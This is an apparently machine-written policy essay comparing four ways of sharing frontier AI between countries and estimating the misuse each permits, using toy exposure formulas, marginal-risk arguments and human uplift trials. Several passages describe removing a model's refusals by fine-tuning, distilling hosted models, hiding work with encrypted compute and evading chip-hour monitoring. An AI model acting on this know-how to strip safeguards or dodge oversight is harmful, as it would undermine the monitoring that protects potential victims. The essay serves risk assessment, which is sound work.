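# Ways of sharing frontier AI between countries and the misuse each allows

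## What can be shared and what each kind of access gives

Frontier AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. The expense keeps nearly every other country from building its own, so there is interest in sharing. A country or institution that has frontier AI can lend others computing power, let them use a model over the internet, give them the model itself, or pass on only what the model has produced. The choice matters for security as well as fairness, because abilities that help a hospital or a water company can also help someone attack one. The four modes of sharing differ in how much a recipient can do without anyone else being able to see or stop it.

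### How developers make and run a model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple calculating units, and together the weights determine how the model answers a user's question.

In pre-training, the developer feeds huge quantities of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on far less data. It changes how the model behaves or makes it better at a particular job. Developers use it to turn a raw text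 predictor into an assistant and to teach the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. A hospital could use it to adapt a general model to its X-ray images.

Once a model is trained, the operator runs it by loading its weights into the memory of a group of chips, which then calculate an answer to each request. The chips and data centres used to train and run models are called compute. Running models takes more compute than it used to because they have begun to work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.

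Most users have no access to the weights. They use a product in which the developer has combined the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search, and filters that block harmful questions or answers. The filters, usage records and the power to close an account are safeguards against misuse that stay with whoever runs the service. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's trained refusals, which a recipient can remove by fine-tuning.

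### Four modes, and one request

| Mode of sharing | What the recipient holds | What the provider still controls | What the recipient can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and products | A finding, a data set, a drug, a repaired program | The model, and the choice of which questions to put to it and which answers to release | Use the result and build on it |
| Hosted access | An account | The weights, the filters, the records, and who may use the model for what | Keep the answers and act on them |
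| Weights | A copy of the model | The terms of a licence, with little means of enforcing them | Run, copy and alter the model, given enough compute |
| Computing power | Chips, or time on them, and no model | The supply of hours and, if the chips stay in its own data centre, the off switch | Run or fine-tune any model it can obtain, and train new ones as far as the allotment stretches |

Suppose a university laboratory wants a small protein that attaches to one molecule on the surface of a virus, for use in a diagnostic test. AI tools such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo can propose candidates, which the laboratory then has to make and test. Many fail, so the laboratory repeats the process.

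If the provider shares only results, the laboratory describes what it needs, and the provider's staff run the model and send back a list of candidate proteins. The laboratory can make and test everything on the list, but if every candidate fails, it must ask again and wait. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives a real case in which DeepMind released its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about protein structures in the virus that causes COVID-19, without building an interface for biologists to query the model themselves.

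With hosted access, the laboratory queries the model itself, as often as its quota permits. It may not need a specialist, since general-purpose AI agents can now operate protein-design tools on instructions in ordinary language. However, the provider can see which molecule interests the laboratory and which proteins the model proposed, and can refuse a request or end the arrangement. It cannot take back answers already given, and a determined customer could save them in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

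A laboratory that has a model's weights runs the model on its own machines. It can fine-tune the model on the results of its failed rounds of experiments, which are often its most valuable data, and keep its unpublished target private. But nobody else can see what the laboratory, or anyone who later copies the weights, asks the model to do.

For this request, lending computing power is nearly the same as giving the laboratory a model, even though chips contain no biology. Most AI tools for biology are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights, so the laboratory can download one and run it on the borrowed chips. The owner of the chips can still end the loan, but it does not choose the tool, and the tool probably has no safeguards against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

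### Dual-use capabilities

Protein design is a dual-use capability, meaning it can be used for good or harm. The same skill can produce a new component for a medicine or an altered version of a known toxin. Finding security flaws in software is also dual-use. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and such a list is equally useful to engineers who want to repair the program and to a criminal who wants to break into it.

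Shevlane adds that a system can be dual-use even if its makers built it only for beneficial purposes, because others can modify it. Researchers demonstrated this by making trivial modifications to a tool for making molecules less toxic, so that it made them more toxic instead. Shevlane therefore distinguishes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, what inputs they may give it, and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building a copy of it, to escape the use controls. Use controls alone give a provider very little control, because a recipient who can retrain the model can remove them.

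### Why "open or closed" is the wrong question

When Shevlane wrote, AI researchers were debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and papers a laboratory should publish and which it should withhold. Shevlane thought this debate left out half the possibilities. A file of weights is information that people can inspect and copy, but on the right computer it is also a tool, and its owner can let others use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane called this kind of controlled arrangement structured access. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used through a programming interface (API) that let their own software send requests to the model. OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it banned and those it would judge case by case, and it could monitor for violations.

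The argument for lending the tool rests on the claim that technical know-how cannot be divided so as to allow some uses and prevent others. A government can disclose how many warheads it has without disclosing where they are, but a user who knows too little about a technology cannot use it at all, and one who knows enough can use it for anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. Users either could not use the model or found replacement code online and had the complete system. Information also spreads between recipients, and the donor cannot take it back.

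*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can examine and improve the system, and the less the developer can control risks. Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting or downloads. Gating is less reliable with downloads because approved recipients can pass the file on. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access.

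Later versions of the scale have finer steps, some of which matter a good deal to a recipient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates plain API access from API access that includes fine-tuning, which lets a customer alter a model without holding a copy. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, adds that a developer can open or restrict each component separately, for instance by publishing the code that runs a model but not the weights. A recipient can also hold a model under restrictions. Shevlane describes encrypted weights that work properly only with a secret key, which the developer can lock inside trusted hardware, though he thinks it is hard to control any software on somebody else's computer. Another intermediate form is a custodial copy, which a chosen government or institute holds under security conditions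 and does not publish.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. This gives a provider unsure of the risks a reason to start with a closed model.

Recipient countries have reason to object to this control, because a provider that can close an account when it detects an attack can also close it over a trade dispute. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, object to reliance on commercial AI services because the owner can withdraw them unilaterally. Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that a free download lets each user run a model but gives them no say over what others do with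 it. His second point seems right. The first is more convincing within one country than between two, since a recipient state has no say over the provider's regulator unless a treaty or joint institution gives it one.

The scale also has a gap when applied to international proposals, because it ranks only access to a model. A recipient can gain something from the results of a fully closed model, even though no outsider can query it. The scale leaves out computing power too.

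### What weights and compute are worth to each other

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access. A developer may publish a model that hardly anyone can afford to run. Tan and colleagues describe weights alone as "inert".

The reason is mostly memory. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Compressed to one byte each, they fill 405 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, holds 80. Solaiman and colleagues give eight H100s as the minimum, which cost at least $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not including servers. At the original two bytes per weight, the model needs 810 gigabytes and eleven chips. Very long inputs take up another 123 gigabytes, which raises the total to twelve chips. Full fine-tuning needs 3.25 terabytes, the memory of about 41 H100s, although other methods of adapting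 a model need less. Models have grown as chips have gained memory. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends running it on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X.

A ministry or a good university can buy a machine like that, but most individuals cannot. Tse and colleagues infer that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That is probably too comforting as a claim about who can use these models at all, because users can rent chips by the hour or go to a company that already runs the model. The five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*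 (2026). Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put that at twice the volume of OpenAI's own API at the end of March. Renting does bring back an intermediary who could keep records or cut a user off, but that intermediary is no longer the developer and may be in a third country.

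What a loan of compute provides also depends on how good the best open-weight models are. Eight chips alone are enough only for modest research, since training a frontier model takes thousands of times as many, but they can run a strong model once its weights are published. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models a little over four months behind the leading closed models, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. A government that lends a few dozen modern chips is in effect also lending a model roughly as capable as the leading closed models of four months earlier, without the filters and usage records of a hosted service.

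## How to estimate what a recipient could misuse

A loan of chips may help an attacker more than an account on a stronger model, so the name of a mode of sharing is a poor guide to its risk. It is more useful to ask the same five questions about every proposal, then estimate how many people could use the shared capability to cause harm and how much it would help them.

### Five questions for every mode

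| Question | Results and products | Hosted access | Weights | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What capability leaves the provider? | Only what the result contains | Answers, but not the model | The whole model, including abilities that further training could bring out | The ability to run any model the recipient can get |
| Can the recipient remove the safeguards? | No, the provider runs the model | No, but users can sometimes trick the model into answering | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes, on any model it loads |
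| Can the provider see the use? | It sees the request, but not what follows | It sees questions and answers | No | It sees how many chips run and for how long, but usually not what they compute |
| Can the provider end access? | It can refuse the next request | Yes | No | Yes, if the chips stay in its data centre |
| Can the recipient pass it on? | Yes | It can pass on answers, or share the account | Yes, as a perfect copy | It can pass on whatever it makes with the chips |

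*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones: more people can access them, users can customise them more, users can run them on their own machines, developers cannot withdraw them, and developers cannot monitor their use. The questions in the table check for these properties in any mode of sharing.

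An estimate should cover what a recipient is able to do, even if the agreement prohibits it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although their licence prohibited military use. The estimate should also cover everyone who could plausibly get hold of what the provider shares, including contractors, students and thieves as well as the ministry that signs the agreement.

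When a recipient gets a model's weights, the capability to estimate is the most that someone could get out of the model after altering it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract through fine-tuning, and a hosted model by how it behaves with its safeguards in place. They add that the distinction is less clear in practice, because customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards too.

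A provider can limit misuse much better if it can both monitor use and end access than if it can do only one. It needs monitoring to know when to end access, and if it can't end access, it can only gather evidence of the misuse it sees.

### From answers to a number

The answers feed into a simple estimate of misuse exposure, the expected harm that a mode of sharing adds:

Exposure = users × share who intend harm × share who get past the safeguards × uplift × harm

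Uplift here is how much the AI raises a person's chance of succeeding, compared with the best alternative they already have. Harm is the lives or money lost if they succeed. The number of users depends partly on whether the recipient can pass the capability on, and a larger share of users will get past the safeguards if the safeguards can be removed. Monitoring and the power to end access lower that share, because a provider can ban a user who is still trying.

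The following toy case compares a hosted model with published weights. Every input is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Users or downloads | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who intend harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of those who get past the safeguards | 5% | 90% |
| Expected successful misusers | 0.05 | 90 |
| The same, if an older open model already supplies 80% of the uplift | 0.01 | 18 |

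A "successful misuser" is someone who gets the model's help for a harmful purpose, whether or not they go on to carry out an attack, which is much harder. The figure of 0.05 for hosted access means there is roughly a one-in-twenty chance of having any successful misusers. The figure for shared weights is 1,800 times as high. The difference in the number of users accounts for a factor of 100, and the difference in safeguards for a factor of only 18. A provider may therefore reduce its exposure more by limiting who has access than by improving the model's refusals.

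The last row multiplies both columns by 0.2 because only a fifth of the uplift is new. The ratio between the modes does not change, so an older open model is no reason to prefer sharing weights to hosting, though it can be a reason to think that neither adds much. The correction applies only if the uplift figure compares the new model with no AI at all. If the figure already compares it with the older model, multiplying by 0.2 counts the same discount twice.

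Multiplying the terms treats them as independent, but they are not. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups who might misuse an open-weight model: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else to download. The share who get past the safeguards can then rise from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent in a day. The share who intend harm also depends on the mode of sharing, because people who intend harm will probably prefer a mode in which nobody monitors their use.

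A custodial copy at a single institute has few users, so this formula gives it a very low risk unless we include the chance that a thief publishes it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the copy leaks to the public and is downloaded a million times, as in the toy case. The expected number of successful misusers is then 0.9, or 18 times the figure for the hosted model, not counting anyone who works at the institute. The estimate for a custodial copy therefore depends almost entirely on how secure the building and its computers are.

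Tse and colleagues recommend making one overall judgement instead of multiplying estimates. They weigh the setting in which people use a model, the actors who might cause harm and the model's capability against society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. Resilience matters for sharing between countries because whether a model is tolerable can depend on how well hospitals and networks are defended, including those outside the recipient country, where victims may also live. Tse and colleagues' caution about false precision is fair, and the 90 in the toy case is not a forecast. The arithmetic is still worth doing because it shows which assumption causes a disagreement.

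### Compared with what?

The adjustment for an older open model is a simple case of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other models, web searches or older tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open models.
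3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found that six had incomplete analyses. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the danger, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

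The steps can lead to very different conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People with photo-editing skills had long been able to make such images, but a fine-tuned open model let people without those skills make them too. The models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, so withdrawing them was not feasible. For automated discovery of software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

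The second verdict is now out of date because AI has improved. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find vulnerabilities automatically. Models are now far better at this, and the reassuring verdict rested on an explicit assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. The method has held up better than the verdict, because writing down the assumption makes it possible to notice when it fails. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only known threats and does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

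A more basic objection is that if each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, every release can look harmless while the total danger grows. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. In the toy case, suppose each new open model gives 1.25 times the uplift of the one before, so that the older model always supplies 80% of the new model's uplift. An assessor would correctly report, ten times in a row, that only a fifth of the new model's uplift is new. After ten releases, the uplift available to everyone would be more than nine times what it was at the start.

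Companies do use moving baselines. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with existing open models before deciding to release it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

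Williams and colleagues think this reasoning often fails even on its own terms. A company can seldom measure a rival's capabilities or safeguards reliably. A second unsafe model can also add to the danger by reaching more users, or because someone can combine its slightly different strengths with those of the first. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

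*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and that accepting that excuse as normal makes it harder to agree on stopping. This objection applies most strongly to a large provider, whose own releases help set the baseline and whose restraint others might match. A small institute cannot lower the baseline by refusing to share a model that is already widely available.

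*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use. A pre-AI baseline is the world without modern AI, for instance with the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Anyone judging a proposal to share AI should ask for the added risk measured against each baseline. The post-AI figure shows how much risk the proposal would add to what already exists, and the pre-AI figure shows whether the total is tolerable. The total can be too high even when the post-AI figure is low, though in that case better defences will probably help more than withholding one more model.

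### What experiments on people have found

Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. The results depend heavily on whether the task takes place on a screen or in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports how biology novices did with and without AI on eight groups of hard questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked under only one. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and novices who had it beat experts using only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. AI didn't help on a virology design task for which the researchers had given everyone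 the key scientific paper, perhaps because much of its value lay in finding the right source. On many tests the models did better alone than the novices did with them, so a more skilful user could have gained more.

In the same study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Replacing the assumed 5% in the toy case with 90% raises the hosted model's expected number of misusers from 0.05 to 0.9. That is still a hundredth of the figure for published weights, but the whole advantage now comes from having fewer users. The substitution is somewhat unfair to hosting, because the participants were answering test questions through the researchers' own platform and were not trying to evade a provider that was looking for attackers.

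The advantage from AI nearly disappeared in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials but no instructions, and the models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

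This result is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further into the procedures at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The researchers' pooled estimate is that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Using even a good estimate of this kind in the exposure formula also requires an estimate of how likely an unaided novice is to complete a harmful project. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000. Making success 1.42 times as likely adds 0.42 in 1,000, so the 90 misusers in the toy case would complete about 0.04 extra projects in total, or about 0.15 at the top of the range. The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and the trial cannot provide a better figure because its participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a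 laboratory or avoid the police. The trial's comparison group also had no AI, so these figures overstate what a new model adds where older ones are already available.

The models in that trial are also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. Many people had attributed the poor results to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. If bad advice was part of the cause, better models will remove that part, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to the uplift from a model shared today.

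Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether a model helped people plan attacks with a wider range of weapons. In the study, which Amazon staff led before the model's release, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. One group used the model from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote a plan without it and used it to revise the plan a day later. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if both new and revised plans improved by a statistically significant amount that was at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only radiological plans met that standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met it in a second test.

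The graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, yet chemical plans showed no material uplift. A provider therefore can't tell from a model's scores on chemistry questions alone how much the model would help an attacker. The grades are also experts' opinions, which nobody can safely check by carrying out the plans.

All three experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about what a trained scientist or a government laboratory would gain. The volunteers were also playing a part, so the experiments cannot show how many real users intend harm, which is the most uncertain input in the toy case.

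Evidence about people is even thinner in cyber security. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on competition exercises. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) has much broader evidence, but from defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any then available to the public. The firms disclosed more vulnerabilities, with no detectable fall in quality and no slowdown in repairs. Attackers could presumably find more flaws with such a model too, but they do not publish what they find, and we cannot tell from the firms' results how many of those flaws an attacker could have used before they were repaired.

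## Sharing computing power

A country can share computing power by shipping chips abroad, by renting out capacity in its own data centres, or by contributing to a pool that several institutions use. The recipient may run the same software in each case, but the sharing country's ability to see and stop the work varies a good deal.

| Form | What the owner can see | What the owner can stop |
|---|---|---|
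| Shipped chips | The buyer and the delivery address, then very little unless inspectors visit | Further deliveries, repairs and software support |
| Rented cloud capacity | Who pays, how many chips run and for how long, and sometimes the programs and files | Any job or account, at once |
| Shared public pool | The same, plus a description of each project | Any project, if the members' agreement allows it |

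Shipping chips gives up the most control, because a buyer can resell them or let others use them over the internet, and the seller may never find out. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips.

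A cloud provider keeps the chips and can end a job within seconds. How much it can see depends on the contract. Some customers rent whole machines and install their own software, so the provider sees running times, electricity use and network traffic but usually not the model or the data. Others submit jobs through the provider's software, which can record the program and the files it opens. Some recent chips can encrypt data while processing it, so even the provider's engineers cannot read it. Hospitals have good reason to want this, but it can also hide the work of someone removing a model's safeguards.

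Tan and colleagues describe several national public pools that differ in who runs them. In the US National AI Research Resource pilot and IndiaAI, governments contract private companies to supply compute and models. Academic and civic institutions jointly develop Empire AI in New York State, while Japan's ABCI is a direct public service. When researchers have to apply for time on a pool, its operators learn what they intend to do, which a commercial provider may never ask. If several countries own the pool, they also have to agree in advance on who can cut off a member's researchers, and on what evidence.

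### What the recipient has to add

Borrowed chips can run any open-weight model, but what a recipient gains from them also depends on its own data and skill.

The same loan of chips can give different recipients different amounts of uplift. Suppose three recipients each borrow eight chips. A ministry with no engineers may leave them idle. A university group can download an open-weight model and use all of its abilities the same day. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could train a biology model on its own unpublished experiments, and might end up with an ability that no public model has.

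A lender of computing power should ask applicants which models and data they plan to use, and ask again when the loan comes up for renewal. A loan that allowed little misuse at first can allow much more a year later if someone has released a better open-weight model. Lack of skill is also becoming less of a barrier to misuse, because AI agents can now do much of the engineering.

### What a thousand chips can do

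Take a pool of 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²² operations a day

California and New York set the threshold in their frontier-model laws at a training run of 10²⁶ operations, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run of that size would occupy the whole pool for about eight years.

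Fine-tuning takes far less. By a common rule of thumb, training needs six operations per active weight per token, two to calculate the output and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Active weights are the ones a model uses for any given token, and in many recent models they are a small fraction of the total. Consider a model with 5 billion active weights, roughly the number in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and a billion tokens of new text, or about 10,000 books:

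6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The pool can perform that many operations in 75 seconds. In practice, loading the model and coordinating a thousand chips would take longer than the calculation, so nobody would use that many chips. Gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights in total. If fine-tuning it takes eight bytes of memory per weight, as fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B does, the job needs the memory of about twelve H100s, which would finish it in under two hours.

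A modest pool therefore cannot build a frontier model but can easily alter an open one. The alteration takes about 21 chip-hours (one chip running for 21 hours), which would cost around $60 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Lending someone that much compute adds almost no risk of misuse if they could rent the same chips with a credit card. It adds more if commercial providers have already turned them away, so a lender should find out why an applicant is not renting.

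A large pool also allows a recipient to run many copies of a model at once. If each chip produces 5,000 tokens a second across all requests, and an AI agent needs 50, then a thousand chips can run 100,000 agents. Both rates are assumptions, and larger models are slower. Someone searching thousands of organisations' networks for flaws would gain far more from running many agents than from finishing a fine-tuning job in a minute instead of two hours. For cyber attacks in particular, the number of chips lent therefore matters, even though a dozen are enough to alter the model.

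### How long frontier training stays out of reach

The eight-year figure assumes that a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, even some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

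"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have needed more, and works through a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. These figures lead to very different waiting times:

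| Operations in the training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years |

A thousand chips are too few for most of these runs, but a large national pool of 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under a year. Newer chips shorten all these times. Nvidia's B300 is about two and a half times as fast as the chip in the example, so a thousand of them would need a little over three years for the same run.

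Training methods also improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. At threefold, the eight-year run would take eleven months if the pool started it two years from now. This would be the quickest plan, and would produce the model about three years from today. At fourfold, the quickest plan would produce it in about two and a half years.

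The pool would then have a model as good as one from 2026, but the leading developers would have moved on, so the conclusion that a modest pool cannot build a frontier model may hold for a long time. However, a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software today will still be able to find them in 2029, unless the hospital has fixed them. For misuse, when a pool can reach a dangerous level of ability matters more than whether it catches up with the leaders.

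Finding out which training methods work is a greater obstacle than the final training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, but also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. On the assumptions used here, a million chips perform 10²⁶ operations in three days. Most of a leading developer's compute must therefore go to other work, including serving customers and testing training methods. A pool of a thousand chips could train a model with a published or stolen method, but it could not run enough experiments to discover that method.

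A recipient could also use a borrowed pool to improve an existing open-weight model through reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Kaplan uses the comparison to show how much reinforcement learning can add. In a hundred days, a thousand chips perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 100,000 times as many as the fine-tuning job above. A recipient with good engineers could use that computing power to make the model more capable at a chosen task as well as to remove its refusals. I expect this to become a problem for lenders well before anyone trains a frontier model from scratch on a borrowed pool.

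backslashN calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since the amount needed for a dangerous model may soon fall below what inspectors can track. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. It also depends on whether developers go on publishing strong weights. As long as they do, a recipient has little reason to spend years training a model that it could download. If governments agreed to stop publication, small pools would become a much more attractive way to get one, and the agreement would have to cover them.

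### Customer checks and workload monitoring

Cloud providers can check customers before giving them access, much as banks do. In a basic check, the provider confirms a customer's identity and means of payment. In a more thorough one, it traces who owns the company and asks what the computing is for. These checks work reasonably well against an organisation that a government has already blacklisted, less well against a new shell company, and hardly at all against a student at an approved university who misuses a legitimate account.

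Monitoring what customers run could catch some of what these checks miss. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip-hours each job uses, along with details such as the user, chip type, model and data. Auditors would verify the totals. The logs are meant to show how much compute each company uses to make AI more capable, so that companies can credibly slow down. Dean and Larsen think a company could cheat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

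An error of 6% may be acceptable for that purpose, but it is far too large for detecting when a customer has altered a model. A thousand-chip pool provides 24,000 chip-hours a day, and 6% of them would be enough for 69 of the fine-tuning jobs described above. The operator can use a log of chip-hours to detect a training run that occupies a fifth of the pool for months, but to detect a two-hour job on twelve chips, the operator would have to know which model the customer loaded and look at the data.

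Inspection at that level reduces users' privacy. The laboratory in the first section wanted to keep its target molecule secret, and a file name in a log could reveal it. A foreign operator's records could show which diseases a health ministry is worried about or which of its networks it is testing for weaknesses. Countries may refuse to use a pool on those terms, or use it only for work they do not mind others seeing.

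The operator could expose fewer users' work by keeping basic records for every job and inspecting the contents only of large jobs or those that give specific grounds for suspicion. An auditor trusted by both the operator and the recipient could hold the records. Some small harmful jobs would get through, but inspecting every job would expose every honest user's work to stop someone who could run the same job elsewhere for $60. The case for inspection is much stronger when a customer wants hundreds of chips for weeks, because that much computing power is harder to get elsewhere.

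### US rules on chip exports and remote access

American export rules have long treated renting out a chip differently from selling one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore give customers remote use of chips they would have needed a licence to import.

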